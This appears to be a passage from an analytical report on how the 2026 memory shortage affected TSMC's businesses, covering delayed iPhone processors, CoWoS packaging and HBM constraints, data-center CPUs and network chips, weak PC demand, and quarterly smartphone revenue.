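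The number of phones is harder to estimate because Apple doesn't publish what it pays for a processor. At $50–100 each, the stock would be enough for 10–20 million phones. Assemblers had reportedly heard that Apple planned to build about 200 million of the new iPhones over their lifetimes, with the foldable model below 10% and the rest split evenly between Pro and standard models. If the Pro and foldable models use the A20 Pro, Apple needs about 105–110 million of these processors, and 10–20% would have been waiting for memory.

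TSMC generally books a sale when the customer takes control of the chips, normally on delivery. Wafers waiting for DRAM at TSMC would therefore usually count as inventory, though Apple's contract, which isn't public, could set different terms. The effect on revenue depends on what happens next:

| What happens | Effect on TSMC's revenue |
|---|---|
| DRAM arrives and TSMC delivers before the quarter ends | None for the quarter |
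| DRAM arrives in time for delivery in the next quarter | Up to $1 billion moves to the next quarter |
| Phone buyers give up, and Apple uses the waiting chips instead of ordering new ones | TSMC still sells the chips but loses later orders |
| Apple expects too little DRAM and orders fewer wafers from the start | TSMC loses the orders unless another customer takes the capacity |

Moving $1 billion between quarters would have been noticeable, because TSMC's third-quarter forecast of $44.6–45.8 billion spanned only $1.2 billion. But over a full year, the delay alone would cost TSMC almost nothing.

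Kuo's version, that Apple had reduced its 2026 hardware shipment plans because of the memory shortage, could be worse for TSMC. If Apple therefore ordered fewer wafers, TSMC lost those sales rather than having them delayed. The loss would not show in TSMC's inventory because there would be no unfinished chips, and smartphone revenue could still grow if Apple had cut back from an even higher plan.

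### Apple's launch and its memory costs

Fortune (2026) reported that in January, Cook said Apple couldn't get enough 3-nanometer processors for its iPhones. By June, memory had also become a serious problem, and Apple raised the prices of its Macs and iPads. Ortutay (2026), in *Tim Cook’s last quarter as Apple CEO*, noted that Apple blamed the memory shortage for the increases but had not yet raised iPhone prices.

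Six days before Culpan's report, Apple's chief financial officer, Kevan Parekh, told investors that he expected shortages to increase significantly in the September quarter and to affect iPhones, Macs and iPads (transcript in Snell, 2026, *One last time, this is Tim*). Partly for that reason, he forecast that iPhone revenue growth would slow to a mid-teens percentage, from 22% in the June quarter. *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Cook compared the rise in memory prices to a "100-year flood".

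These warnings fit Culpan's report but don't confirm it. tbreak reported that Cook attributed the constraints to demand for chips on advanced nodes, which had exceeded Apple's forecasts. Some products may therefore have been waiting for processors from TSMC, whereas Culpan reported that processors were waiting for memory.

In September Apple launched the iPhone 18 Pro, the Pro Max and its foldable phone, the iPhone Duo. iPhone revenue for the quarter was $57.6 billion, up 17.5% from a year earlier and slightly above Apple's forecast. Apple (2026) called it a record for a September quarter. This doesn't show whether Culpan or Kuo was right, because Culpan's sources had also expected enough phones for the launch.

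The quarter's results also provide little evidence about supply after the launch. Apple presented the phones on 9 September and the quarter ended on 26 September, so at most 17 days of sales could include the new models. Apple's results for the December quarter will provide better evidence.

By November, the supply of processors was improving. *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026) reports that Sabih Khan, Apple's chief operating officer, said TSMC's new 2-nanometer production had relieved the older nodes. TSMC's 2-nanometer revenue also rose sharply in the third quarter, which suggests that any blockage was partial or short. If Apple was the main customer on the node, revenue could hardly have risen so sharply with most A20 Pro processors stuck in TSMC's factories.

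Memory kept getting more expensive. Apple's gross margin fell from 50.1% in the June quarter to 47.9% in the September quarter (Herrera, 2026, *Apple outpaces sales expectations*). US tariff refunds had added about two percentage points to the first figure and about one to the second. Without them, the margin fell from roughly 48.1% to 46.9%, a decline that Evans (2026), in *Apple Q4 financials*, attributed to memory costs. Apple forecast 45–46% for the December quarter, when it expected no refund. Snell attributed that whole drop to memory too, but Parekh said the cloud costs of Apple's new Siri would also affect the margin.

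John Ternus, who had succeeded Cook in September, expected memory prices to keep rising after December. Apple's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing grew by $33 billion in one quarter, which Snell attributed to the memory crisis. Higher prices can explain part of the increase, but commitments also grow when a company orders more parts or signs longer contracts, so some of the $33 billion may have helped Apple secure future supply.

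Apple's customers mostly behaved as Wei had predicted in January. Apple raised its prices, and iPhone and Mac sales still grew strongly. *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026) lists growth of 23.7% for the Mac, although iPad revenue fell 10.4%. But Apple couldn't finish enough devices to satisfy its customers. Khan said in November that Apple still could not meet demand and expected Macs and iPads to remain in short supply through the holidays.

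## Packaging for AI chips

AI accelerators depend on memory at least as directly as Apple's A20 Pro does. TSMC packages the most powerful ones with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which only memory makers can supply, so an HBM shortage could slow TSMC's fastest-growing business. Wei's January answers on memory covered only phones and PCs.

### How CoWoS joins a processor to its memory

An AI accelerator has to fetch data from memory extremely fast. A plug-in memory module exchanges data with the processor over 64 wires, whereas a stack of HBM uses 1,024, or 2,048 in the newest generation. An ordinary circuit board has no room for that many, so the processor and the memory need much finer wiring between them. CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate, provides it. In outline, the work goes like this:

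1. A memory maker stacks DRAM chips on a base die, which handles the stack's communication with the processor, and ships the finished HBM. (A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer.)
2. TSMC makes the accelerator's compute dies, tests them and cuts them apart.
3. On a separate wafer, TSMC builds interposers, thin layers that carry the fine wiring.
4. TSMC places the compute dies and the HBM side by side on each interposer, solders them down with tiny bumps and fills the gaps with resin.
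5. TSMC thins the wafer, adds larger bumps underneath and cuts it into separate modules.
6. Each module goes onto a substrate, a small circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for the server's main board.

The HBM must arrive by the fourth step, or the compute dies have to wait. Mistakes from that step on are expensive because when a package fails, the good dies and HBM in it are usually lost.

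### Why larger packages use up capacity

Chip designers want more compute dies and more HBM in each package. They measure package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 8.6 square centimeters. TSMC's 5.5-reticle CoWoS is in volume production, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). A 14-reticle version with around 10 large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks is due in 2028, and Focus Taiwan reported plans for a version with 24 stacks in 2029.

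TSMC's CoWoS capacity is usually counted in wafers, and a wafer holds far fewer large interposers than small ones. The counts below assume square interposers and ignore the wafer's unusable rim.

| Interposer size | Area | Number on a 12-inch wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reticles | 26 cm² | about 21 |
| 5.5 reticles | 47 cm² | about 10 |
| 14 reticles | 120 cm² | about 3 |

The largest size has less than five times the area of the smallest, but a wafer holds only a seventh as many, because big squares waste more space along the round edge. TSMC is therefore developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. In April, Wei said a pilot line was under construction and production was a couple of years away.

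Larger packages are also harder to build. Silicon and the substrate expand by different amounts when heated, so a big package tends to warp, and it contains more parts that can fail. If a package has 30 dies and stacks and each one has a 99% chance of working after assembly, only 74% of the packages work. Raising that chance to 99.9% increases the share of working packages to 97%. Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said that in packages larger than three reticles, every component has to meet car-industry quality standards, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS"* (2026).

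### Packaging revenue and spending

On the January call, Laura Chen of Citigroup asked how much advanced packaging contributed to revenue. In TSMC's corrected version of Huang's answer, the share was about 8% in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and was expected to be a low-teens percentage in 2026.

Packaging revenue grew by about 70% in a year, or at least $5 billion, from $7.2 billion (8% of $90.1 billion) to $12.2 billion (10% of $122.4 billion). Phone chips added less, $4.4 billion, though the two figures probably overlap because TSMC also packages iPhone processors. If a "low-teens" share means 11–13%, TSMC's January revenue forecast implied packaging revenue of $17–21 billion in 2026. With the 44% total growth that TSMC forecast in October, the same share would be $19–23 billion.

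TSMC's capital spending on packaging is harder to estimate. After July's increase, the 10–20% of the capital budget that covers packaging, testing, mask making and other items came to between $6 billion and $12.8 billion, and packaging's share could be well below either figure. Huang said in January that packaging used to take about 10% of the budget or less.

Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs suggested in July that TSMC report packaging separately. Wei replied that TSMC moves money to wherever the bottleneck is, whether in wafer production or packaging. He said machines for testing chips had also become scarce because some products now need more of them. This is a reasonable excuse for a wide range, but investors still cannot tell how quickly TSMC is addressing a shortage that Wei himself described as serious.

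### From "very tight" to a limit on customers

In April, Wei called advanced packaging capacity "very tight" and said TSMC had to work with outside packaging firms. In July, he told Arthur Lai of Macquarie that capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (TSMC's transcript).

Lai had asked about EMIB-T, a rival method from Intel. It embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate only where two dies need to exchange data, so it doesn't need a large interposer. Wei said he welcomed it and hoped it would succeed, because it would help TSMC sell wafers, which bring in most of its revenue.

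As long as packaging is short, TSMC earns more by letting Intel package some of its chips than by losing the orders. Suppose an AI chip earns TSMC $3 for the wafer work and $1 for the packaging. If nobody can package the chip, the customer has no reason to order it and TSMC loses $4. If Intel packages it, TSMC loses only $1.

Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether customers who use Intel for packaging might also have it make their chips. Wei answered that packaging and chipmaking are different businesses, or else ASE, the Taiwanese packaging company, would already compete with TSMC in making chips. The comparison is weak because ASE, unlike Intel, has no advanced chip factories to offer its packaging customers. A chip designer that has spent a year working with Intel's engineers on packaging may find it easier to try Intel for a chip as well, though, as Wei said, such a move takes years.

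Intel's packages are close to TSMC's in size. TrendForce quotes Intel as offering more than 6 reticles now and more than 12 by 2028. Intel seems to be further behind in yield, the share of packages that work. In May, Focus Taiwan reported yields of more than 98% for TSMC's 5.5-reticle package and about 90% for Intel's EMIB-T. The companies may count failures differently, but a gap of that size matters more when memory is scarce. If each package holds 12 HBM stacks and a failed package loses them all, 1,000 packages would waste 240 stacks at a 98% yield and 1,200 at 90%.

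### How fast capacity is growing

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures come from outside sources. The newsletter longyield cites Deloitte for the 2024 and 2025 figures in *tsmc at the center of the ai boom*. The 2026 and 2028 figures come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which draws on Taiwanese press reports. The 2027 figure is market talk reported in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

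| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 35,000 | longyield |
| End of 2025 | 70,000 (projection) | longyield |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 (estimate) | AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 (market talk) | Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 (reported plan) | AsiaAI.FYI |

The early figures are consistent with Jun He's statement in August that TSMC had nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years. But wafer capacity overstates the growth in packages, because fewer large packages fit on each wafer. If every customer had moved from 3-reticle to 5.5-reticle packages during 2026, monthly output would have fallen from about 1.5 million packages on 70,000 wafers at the start of the year to about 1.3 million on 130,000 wafers at the end. Each of the later packages would have contained more computing power, and in practice customers switch at different times, but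 the example helps explain how TSMC could almost double its capacity and still not have enough.

TSMC can't speed up its packaging expansion much at short notice. Chen reported in July that packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive and that suppliers were still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them. Machines ordered that month would arrive between February and April 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would then have to install them.

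### Outside packaging firms

ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and the American company Amkor take some of the packaging work that TSMC lacks the capacity to do. In July, CNA's *台積電CoWoS供不應求 封測台廠、英特爾受惠訂單外溢* (2026) also named Powertech, the testing company KYEC and Intel as beneficiaries of the overflow. These firms have little spare capacity themselves. ASE's chief operating officer, Tien Wu, said customers had absorbed the capacity ASE built over the past few years almost immediately, according to *ASE sees AI demand stretching packaging capacity into 2030* (Wang, 2026).

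DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that 26 million high-end accelerators for cloud data centers will ship in 2027 and that TSMC will package 85.8% of them. That leaves about 3.7 million for other companies to package.

TSMC's CoWoS lines were still full in late November and it was serving accelerators first, so orders to package server processors were moving to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). In August, however, Morgan Stanley expected demand for processors that run AI agents to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share, according to Yang's *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (2026).

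### Wafers, packaging or memory

As with phones, the scarcest part limits how many accelerators can be finished. In 2026, people in the industry disagreed about which part was scarcest, or at least gave different answers at different times.

| Month in 2026 | Who | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| January | A cloud company, as quoted by Wei | Silicon from TSMC |
| April | TSMC's customers, as summarized by Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan | Wafers |
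| July | Wei | Packaging, with a "very big" gap in advanced wafers too |
| August | Jun He | Memory first, then substrates |
| October | Wei | Wafers |

The best evidence that memory was the tightest limit comes from Jun He, who told a conference on 11 August that CoWoS supply was "getting very close" to demand and named memory and ABF substrates as the bottlenecks. ABF is the insulating film in the substrates under large chips. A subheading in Wallstreetcn's article says substrates have replaced memory as the bottleneck, but the article's account of his remarks ranks them second to memory. EMIB-T would not avoid a substrate shortage, since its bridges are built into the substrates.

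Jun He's statement warrants caution. He runs the packaging business, so he had an interest in saying that the main problem now lay elsewhere. He also spoke of memory in general, which could include the DRAM modules in AI servers as well as HBM.

His optimism about CoWoS is also hard to reconcile with Wei's complaint less than four weeks earlier and with the full lines in November. The two men may both have been right. If TSMC gives accelerators priority and sends server processors elsewhere, it can nearly meet demand for accelerators while its packaging as a whole remains in very short supply.

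In July, Wei called the gap in advanced wafers "very big", began to say "Bigger than…" and then broke off, saying he did not want to comment on memory. According to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, he said in October that the wafer gap was still very large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests.

If HBM had long been by far the scarcest part, chip designers would have had compute dies they couldn't use and would eventually have ordered fewer wafers and less packaging. There was no sign of this by November. TSMC's HPC revenue rose 22% in the third quarter alone, and CoWoS had no free capacity. Memory may have limited how many AI servers the industry could build, but it had not visibly limited what TSMC sold for them. The evidence fits three shortages of similar size better than a single dominant shortage.

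That could change as TSMC expands. Every wafer of packaging capacity it adds needs more HBM, but memory makers may not expand HBM at the same pace, because they can earn as much or more from ordinary server memory. If they don't, TSMC would have spent billions of dollars on packaging lines that stand partly idle. 张 reported that in October Laura Chen asked how TSMC would avoid building too much if HBM, substrates or electricity held back its customers.

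### HBM base dies

TSMC also earns money from HBM itself. Memory makers traditionally made the base die at the bottom of each stack in their own factories. Faster HBM needs a more capable base die, and some memory makers now order it from a foundry. In April, Wei listed HBM base dies among the products that use TSMC's 3-nanometer technologies. TSMC counts them in its AI accelerator revenue and does not give a separate figure.

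Making base dies is probably a small business compared with making the accelerators. If the 26 million accelerators expected in 2027 used eight memory stacks each, they would need 208 million base dies. A base die is roughly as large as a phone processor, so at 500 to a wafer, they would take about 416,000 wafers, or 2.5% of what TSMC planned to ship in 2026. TSMC will make only some of these dies, though a 3-nanometer wafer sells for much more than its average wafer.

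TSMC earns more from base dies when memory makers produce more HBM stacks, not from higher HBM prices, which benefit the memory makers. The 3-nanometer base dies also use capacity that TSMC could sell to phone and AI customers, so part of the revenue replaces revenue from other orders. Each stack needs a base die, so a shortage of TSMC's wafers can also limit the supply of HBM.

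## Processors and network chips for data centers

HPC brought in 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and AI accelerators a high-teens percentage. If TSMC counts all its accelerators in HPC, other HPC chips brought in about 40% of revenue, or $47–50 billion. That is at least 30% more than TSMC earned from smartphone chips. Many of these other HPC chips go into the same data centers as the accelerators, but some go into PCs, whose buyers are at least as exposed to high memory prices as phone buyers.

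### What HPC contains besides accelerators

TSMC's annual report lists the other HPC chips as server processors, high-speed network chips, PC processors, consumer graphics chips, and FPGAs, which customers can reconfigure after manufacture. The HPC platform also covers tablets, game consoles and cellular base stations. TSMC doesn't publish the revenue from any of these chips.

TSMC defines AI accelerators narrowly. On its April call, Su said the term covers GPUs, custom AI chips and HBM controllers that train or run AI models in data centers. It excludes network chips and general-purpose processors (CPUs), even those that sit in the same rack as the GPUs and were ordered only because of them.

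TSMC's largest customer, Customer A, is probably Nvidia. It spent $23.4 billion in 2025, about as much as TSMC earned from all AI accelerators. TSMC also makes accelerators for AMD and for cloud companies that design their own, so if Customer A is Nvidia, a good part of its spending must fall outside TSMC's accelerator figure. Nvidia also sells CPUs, network chips and graphics cards for games, which would explain the difference. TSMC hasn't explained how it calculates the figure, so it may also leave out some packaging revenue.

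Wei made a similar point on TSMC's January call. Chan's question had also covered network chips and general servers, and Su summarized it as one about "non-AI demand". Wei objected that some of these chips are called non-AI "but actually they're related to AI". His examples were network processors and switches, which he said were still growing very strongly. He did not mention general servers, although their CPUs became one of TSMC's main themes six months later.

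### Network chips

A large AI model runs on many accelerators at once, which have to exchange results after every training step. If the network is slow, expensive accelerators sit idle waiting for data. In January, Wei mentioned both "scale-up" networks, which link the accelerators in a rack so closely that they can work almost like one large chip, and "scale-out" networks, which link the racks to each other.

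Both kinds use switches. A switch receives a packet of data, reads the address on it and sends it out through the port that leads there. Without switches, every accelerator would need a direct connection to every other one. That would take 2,556 cables for 72 accelerators and about 50 million for 10,000.

Demand for switches can grow faster than demand for accelerators because bigger networks need more layers of switches. Suppose each switch has 64 ports. In a standard two-layer design, 96 switches can connect 2,048 accelerators at full speed, or one switch for every 21 accelerators. A third layer raises the limit to 65,536 accelerators but requires 5,120 switches, or one for every 13. The larger network therefore needs about two thirds more switches per accelerator.

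TSMC also hopes to earn more from each switch. Data usually leaves a switch chip as an electrical signal and travels along copper to a separate module, which turns it into light for the fiber-optic cable. The copper wastes more power as speeds rise. TSMC's COUPE (Compact Universal Photonic Engine) converts the signal to light in a small stack of chips that can sit right beside the switch chip. In July, Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna asked when COUPE would contribute materially to revenue. Wei said production had just started and that he expected COUPE to become "fairly important" in the next few years, according to TSMC's transcript.

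Switches use little DRAM compared with servers, so expensive memory barely changes their cost. But if a memory shortage delays 10% of the servers in a new data center, the owner can also put off buying some of the switches. COUPE also depends on an outside laser for its light. In October, Laura Chen told TSMC's management that lasers for networks were in short supply, as 张 reported.

### CPUs and AI agents

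An accelerator does a great many similar calculations at once, but it needs a CPU to run the rest of the server. The CPU starts programs, fetches and prepares data, and sends work to the accelerators. When a chatbot answers a simple question, the CPU has little to do while the accelerators produce the text.

An AI agent gives the CPU much more work. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The model, running on accelerators, writes a command to search the code, and a CPU runs it. The model reads the result and writes a change, and a CPU runs the tests. If there are errors, the model reads them and tries again. A task like this may take dozens of rounds, each using CPU time and DRAM.

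In April, Wei described this as a shift from a "query mode" to a "command and action mode", but he used it to explain demand for computing in general. By July he was more specific, saying that AI agents were causing a resurgence of CPUs in AI data centers, which added to the demand for accelerators. In October he named CPUs for agents and network chips as two further sources of demand, according to 张.

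Some evidence from outside TSMC's management supports this. Charles Shi of Needham pointed out in April that Nvidia had added more CPUs to its Vera Rubin SuperPOD, a large AI system that it sells as a unit. Server CPU orders had also moved from TSMC to outside packaging firms by late November, which is further evidence, though TSMC's priority for accelerators partly explains the shift.

Wei said in July that TSMC would benefit whichever type of CPU customers chose. The types differ in their instruction sets, the basic commands a processor understands. Intel and AMD use x86, Nvidia and several cloud companies use Arm for their own designs, and RISC-V is a newer, open alternative. Wei said the companies behind them are "almost all TSMC's customers".

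TSMC does not make almost all data center CPUs, because Intel, though a TSMC customer, makes the main parts of its server processors in its own factories. In April, Wei called Intel a "formidable" competitor. TSMC gets the order for the main chips if a cloud company buys an AMD processor for its AI agents, but may get little or nothing if the company buys an Intel one. TSMC can also lose orders for specialized AI chips to other foundries. Shi noted in April that Samsung made Nvidia's LPU, a type of processor Nvidia had recently acquired, and Wei replied that TSMC was working with the customer on the next generation.

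### Why TSMC leaves CPUs out of its AI figure

Shi asked in April whether TSMC would start counting data-center CPUs as AI chips and publish revised figures for earlier years. Wei agreed that CPUs were becoming more important in AI data centers, but said TSMC could not tell a conventional server CPU from an AI server CPU. TSMC corrected the wording of this answer after the call. Wei also said TSMC might count CPUs as AI chips someday.

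Many processors are hard to classify as AI or non-AI chips. AMD can sell the same server CPU to a bank for its accounts and to a cloud company for its AI agents, and TSMC delivers the chips before customers install them. A cloud company can also move a server from one job to the other.

TSMC could still reasonably count some CPUs as AI chips, such as those Nvidia designed mainly to work beside its own accelerators. The difficulty with CPUs also does not explain why TSMC leaves out network chips, some of which serve only to connect accelerators.

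The accelerator figure therefore understates how much of TSMC's business depends on AI. If half of the other HPC revenue came from chips for AI data centers, AI would have accounted for nearly 40% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, well above the 29% from smartphones. The one-half share is an assumption, but even a quarter would raise AI's share of revenue to almost 30%.

### Dividing wafers between CPUs and accelerators

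In July, Laura Chen asked Wei how he saw CPU growth compared with that of GPUs and other accelerators. He gave no figures, but said TSMC makes all of them with the same kind of advanced technology and was working with customers to allocate wafers to keep the numbers of CPUs, GPUs and XPUs (custom AI chips) in balance.

Data centers need a balance of these chips, because extra GPUs are of little use without the CPUs to run their servers. But when TSMC can't make more wafers, making more CPUs means making fewer of other chips. The example below assumes 7,000 wafers, each holding either 50 accelerators or 150 CPUs.

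| | One CPU for two accelerators | One CPU for each accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for accelerators | 6,000 | 5,250 |
| Wafers for CPUs | 1,000 | 1,750 |
| Accelerators made | 300,000 | 262,500 |
| CPUs made | 150,000 | 262,500 |

Here agents double the number of CPUs that each accelerator needs. TSMC then makes 75% more CPUs and 12.5% fewer accelerators from the same number of wafers. Wei was right that CPUs add to demand, but until TSMC has more capacity, they can't add much to its revenue unless a CPU wafer sells for more than the wafer it replaces.

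This flexibility is still valuable during a memory shortage. If a lack of HBM forced chip designers to delay some accelerators, TSMC could use part of the freed capacity for CPUs, most of which use plug-in DRAM modules instead. This would help less if those modules were just as scarce.

### Servers and expensive memory

Memory makers have given servers priority during the shortage, and TSMC expected server shipments to keep growing in 2026. Without that priority, server CPUs might be the chips most exposed to the shortage, because servers use so much DRAM. A server with 1,024 gigabytes has as much as 64 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

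Owners of AI servers can tolerate high memory prices because DRAM modules are a small part of what they pay. Suppose 1,024 gigabytes used to cost $4,000 and now costs $20,000. The extra $16,000 adds about 5% to the price of a $300,000 server with eight accelerators. An owner who refused to pay it would leave much more expensive chips unused. (HBM is a separate cost, included in the price of the accelerators.)

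Adding the same $16,000 to the price of an ordinary $12,000 server more than doubles it. A hospital or small manufacturer might well wait another year to replace its old servers. Large cloud companies also buy ordinary servers, but they can afford to pay more. Since TSMC can't tell AI server CPUs from conventional ones, it can't say how many of its CPUs go to buyers who might give up the purchase.

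Late memory is less of a risk to TSMC's sales of server CPUs than to its sales of Apple's A20 Pro. TSMC can finish and deliver most server CPUs without any DRAM, because the server maker plugs in the modules later. Late modules therefore don't delay these sales, although customers may order less once they have too many CPUs in stock.

Even cloud companies can tolerate rising memory costs only up to a point. TrendForce's estimates imply that their spending on everything except memory, including processors, network equipment, buildings and power, would fall by about 9% in 2027, even though their total spending would grow by 50%. Memory's share of the total would rise from 47% to 68%. Of every $100 spent in 2026, $53 would be left for everything else. In 2027 the total would be $150, with $48 left.

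TSMC does not expect this. According to 张, TSMC plans to more than double the yearly capacity of its 2-nanometer family in 2027, citing demand from phones, AI and other HPC chips. TrendForce's estimate may be too high, or cloud companies may spend more than TrendForce expects. They could also cut spending on buildings before chips. But if the estimate is roughly right, memory could take money away from TSMC's data center customers, in the market TSMC considers safest.

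### PC processors

PC processors are the weak point in HPC. Gangwar reported in December that IDC expects PC shipments to fall about 14% in 2026 and to fall again in 2027. IDC had earlier forecast an 11.3% drop for 2026. In January, Wei had still expected very minimal growth in the number of PCs.

Memory probably explains much of the fall in PC shipments, but not necessarily all of it. TSMC's annual report attributes part of HPC's growth in 2025 to PC upgrades and strong demand from businesses, and a company that replaced its PCs that year had little reason to buy more in 2026. The report names memory as a reason for weaker sales of phones and of consumer electronics such as televisions, but gives no cause for the fall it forecasts in PC shipments.

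Wei's argument about high-end buyers is weaker for PCs than for phones. In January he referred to "high-end smartphone or PCs", which could mean expensive PCs or PCs in general. When Sunny Lin asked in April whether weak consumer demand had begun to affect TSMC's phone and PC orders, Wei acknowledged that memory prices had made both markets "a little bit softer". He added that high-end smartphones continued to do better, to TSMC's advantage, but did not say the same of PCs.

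Expensive PCs also tend to contain more memory. If 16 gigabytes of DRAM cost $200 more than before, a $600 laptop with that much memory goes up by a third. A $2,000 laptop with 32 gigabytes goes up by $400, or 20%, which is a smaller percentage but still noticeable.

Apple's Mac sales grew strongly despite a price increase, which shows that some buyers will pay more. TSMC should have benefited, because it makes the Mac's main processors. It is less well placed with cheaper PCs and with tablets such as the iPad, whose sales fell. Sales of game consoles may also fall, because consoles need DRAM and are sold mainly to households.

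TSMC is well protected if its PC customers order less, because many PC processors use advanced nodes that AI customers also want. For several generations, AMD has built most of its desktop processors and many of its server processors from the same small compute dies. If desktop sales fall, AMD can put more of these dies into servers, even after TSMC has made them. Apple can't do anything similar with surplus iPhone processors.

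### How AI growth hides weak PC sales

TSMC doesn't disclose how much it earns from chips for PCs, tablets and consoles, so the table shows results for three possible shares of 2025 revenue. The calculations assume that revenue from these chips falls by 14%, in line with IDC's forecast for PC shipments, and that no other customer takes the freed wafer capacity.

| Assumed share of TSMC's revenue | Revenue in 2025 | Loss | Reduction in HPC growth |
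|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6.1 billion | $0.9 billion | 1.2 percentage points |
| 10% | $12.2 billion | $1.7 billion | 2.4 percentage points |
| 15% | $18.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 3.6 percentage points |

With the middle assumption, TSMC would lose slightly more from these devices than the $1.5 billion it lost in the earlier example of a shrinking phone market. The loss could be smaller, since the chips may become more valuable and AMD or an AI company may use the wafers. But the memory risk clearly extends beyond the smartphone platform, although most of the discussion in January was about phones.

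Investors would struggle to see such a loss in TSMC's results. At the growth rate TSMC forecast in January, accelerators alone would add roughly $12 billion to HPC revenue in a year, about seven times the loss in the middle row.

Even a severe decline in revenue from PC, tablet and console chips would not be visible in TSMC's quarterly figures, because TSMC counts these chips within HPC. HPC revenue rose by about $4.6 billion from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, based on the shares in TSMC's April and July transcripts. Suppose PC, tablet and console chips brought in $3 billion in the first quarter. The rest of HPC would have grown by about $4.6 billion if that revenue stayed flat, and by about $5.6 billion if it fell by a third.

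## TSMC's results and statements after January 2026

TSMC's smartphone revenue grew in the first half of 2026, though more slowly than the rest of its business. In the third quarter, smartphone revenue was about 2% lower than a year earlier in US dollars. Wei had denied any impact in January, but in April he acknowledged that memory prices were hurting cheaper phones and PCs. He repeated his warnings about consumer markets in July and October. Over the same months, he raised his forecast for TSMC's total growth in 2026 from close to 30% to about 44%.

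### Platform results for three quarters

The table gives each platform's share of revenue, with the change from the previous quarter in brackets. The figures come from TSMC's April and July transcripts and 张's account of the October call.

| Platform | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | 61% (+20%) | 66% (+20%) | 68% (+22%) |
| Smartphone | 26% (−11%) | 22% (−4%) | 21% (+10%) |
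| Internet of Things | 6% (+12%) | 5% (+4%) | 4% (+5%) |
| Automotive | 4% (−7%) | 4% (+15%) | 4% (+23%) |
| Consumer electronics | 1% (+28%) | 1% (+5%) | 1% (−12%) |

Phone revenue normally drops after the autumn peak, so the first-quarter fall says little by itself. A comparison with the same quarters of 2025 is fairer:

| Quarter of 2026 | Total revenue | Smartphone revenue | Smartphone revenue a year earlier | Change | Change in all other revenue |
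|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $35.9 billion | $9.3 billion | $7.1 billion | +31% | +44% |
| Second | $40.2 billion | $8.9 billion | $8.0 billion | +11% | +42% |
| Third | $46.7 billion | $9.7 billion | $9.9 billion | −2% | +60% |

Over the nine months, TSMC earned about $28.0 billion from smartphone chips, $2.9 billion more than a year earlier. All of that growth came in the first half.

Smartphones' falling share of revenue overstates the weakness of TSMC's phone business. Smartphones brought in 30% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 21% a year later. The share would still have dropped to 21% if phone revenue had stayed at $9.9 billion. Growth in other chips, mostly for AI, accounts for nearly all of the drop.

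### How firm the third-quarter decline is

A 2% change is small enough for rounding to matter. Multiplying the rounded share by total revenue gives between $9.6 billion and $10.0 billion for the third quarter, which could be a rise or a fall. The estimates in the table start from the exact figure for the fourth quarter of 2025, NT$330.5 billion, and apply TSMC's growth rates for each quarter since. This gives about NT$311 billion, or $9.7 billion. The growth rates are also rounded, but using them narrows the range to a fall of roughly 1–4%.

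This method works only if TSMC calculates its quarterly growth rates in NT dollars, which its 2025 figures indicate it does. BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* lists smartphone growth of 19% for the third quarter of 2025, which matches the NT dollar growth in TSMC's accounts. In US dollars, smartphone growth was about 23%, because total revenue rose 10.1% in US dollars that quarter but 6.0% in NT dollars (TSMC, 2025).

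The decline appears only in US dollars. In NT dollars, phone revenue grew 26% in the first quarter, 13% in the second and 5% in the third. The third-quarter results differ between the two currencies because the US dollar rose from about NT$29.9 in the third quarter of 2025 to NT$32.0 a year later. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports total revenue growth of 50.9% in NT dollars and 41.2% in US dollars. The US dollar figures are the better guide to what TSMC's phone customers spent.

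In both currencies, phone revenue was growing quickly at the start of the year, but by the autumn it had almost stopped growing or begun to shrink.

### A strong winter and a weak summer

TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips fell only 11% from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, half the 22% drop of a year earlier. At the time, memory prices were rising faster than at any other point in the shortage, and Qualcomm's customers were already cutting their orders.

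Because wafers take months to make, many of the chips TSMC delivered in the first quarter came from 2025 orders. The first quarter is therefore a poor test of how the memory shortage affected TSMC.

In the second quarter, when customers had had more time to react, phone revenue fell another 4%, compared with a 7% rise in the same quarter of 2025. In the third quarter it rose 10%, about half as much as a year earlier, even though Apple was preparing new iPhones. One would expect weaker phone sales to take roughly this long to affect a foundry's revenue.

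TSMC's phone revenue held up far better than Qualcomm's, which fell 26% year over year in the third quarter. Other customers must have made up for most of the revenue TSMC lost from companies like Qualcomm. Apple is the most likely one, given strong iPhone sales, but TSMC doesn't publish the figures that would confirm this.

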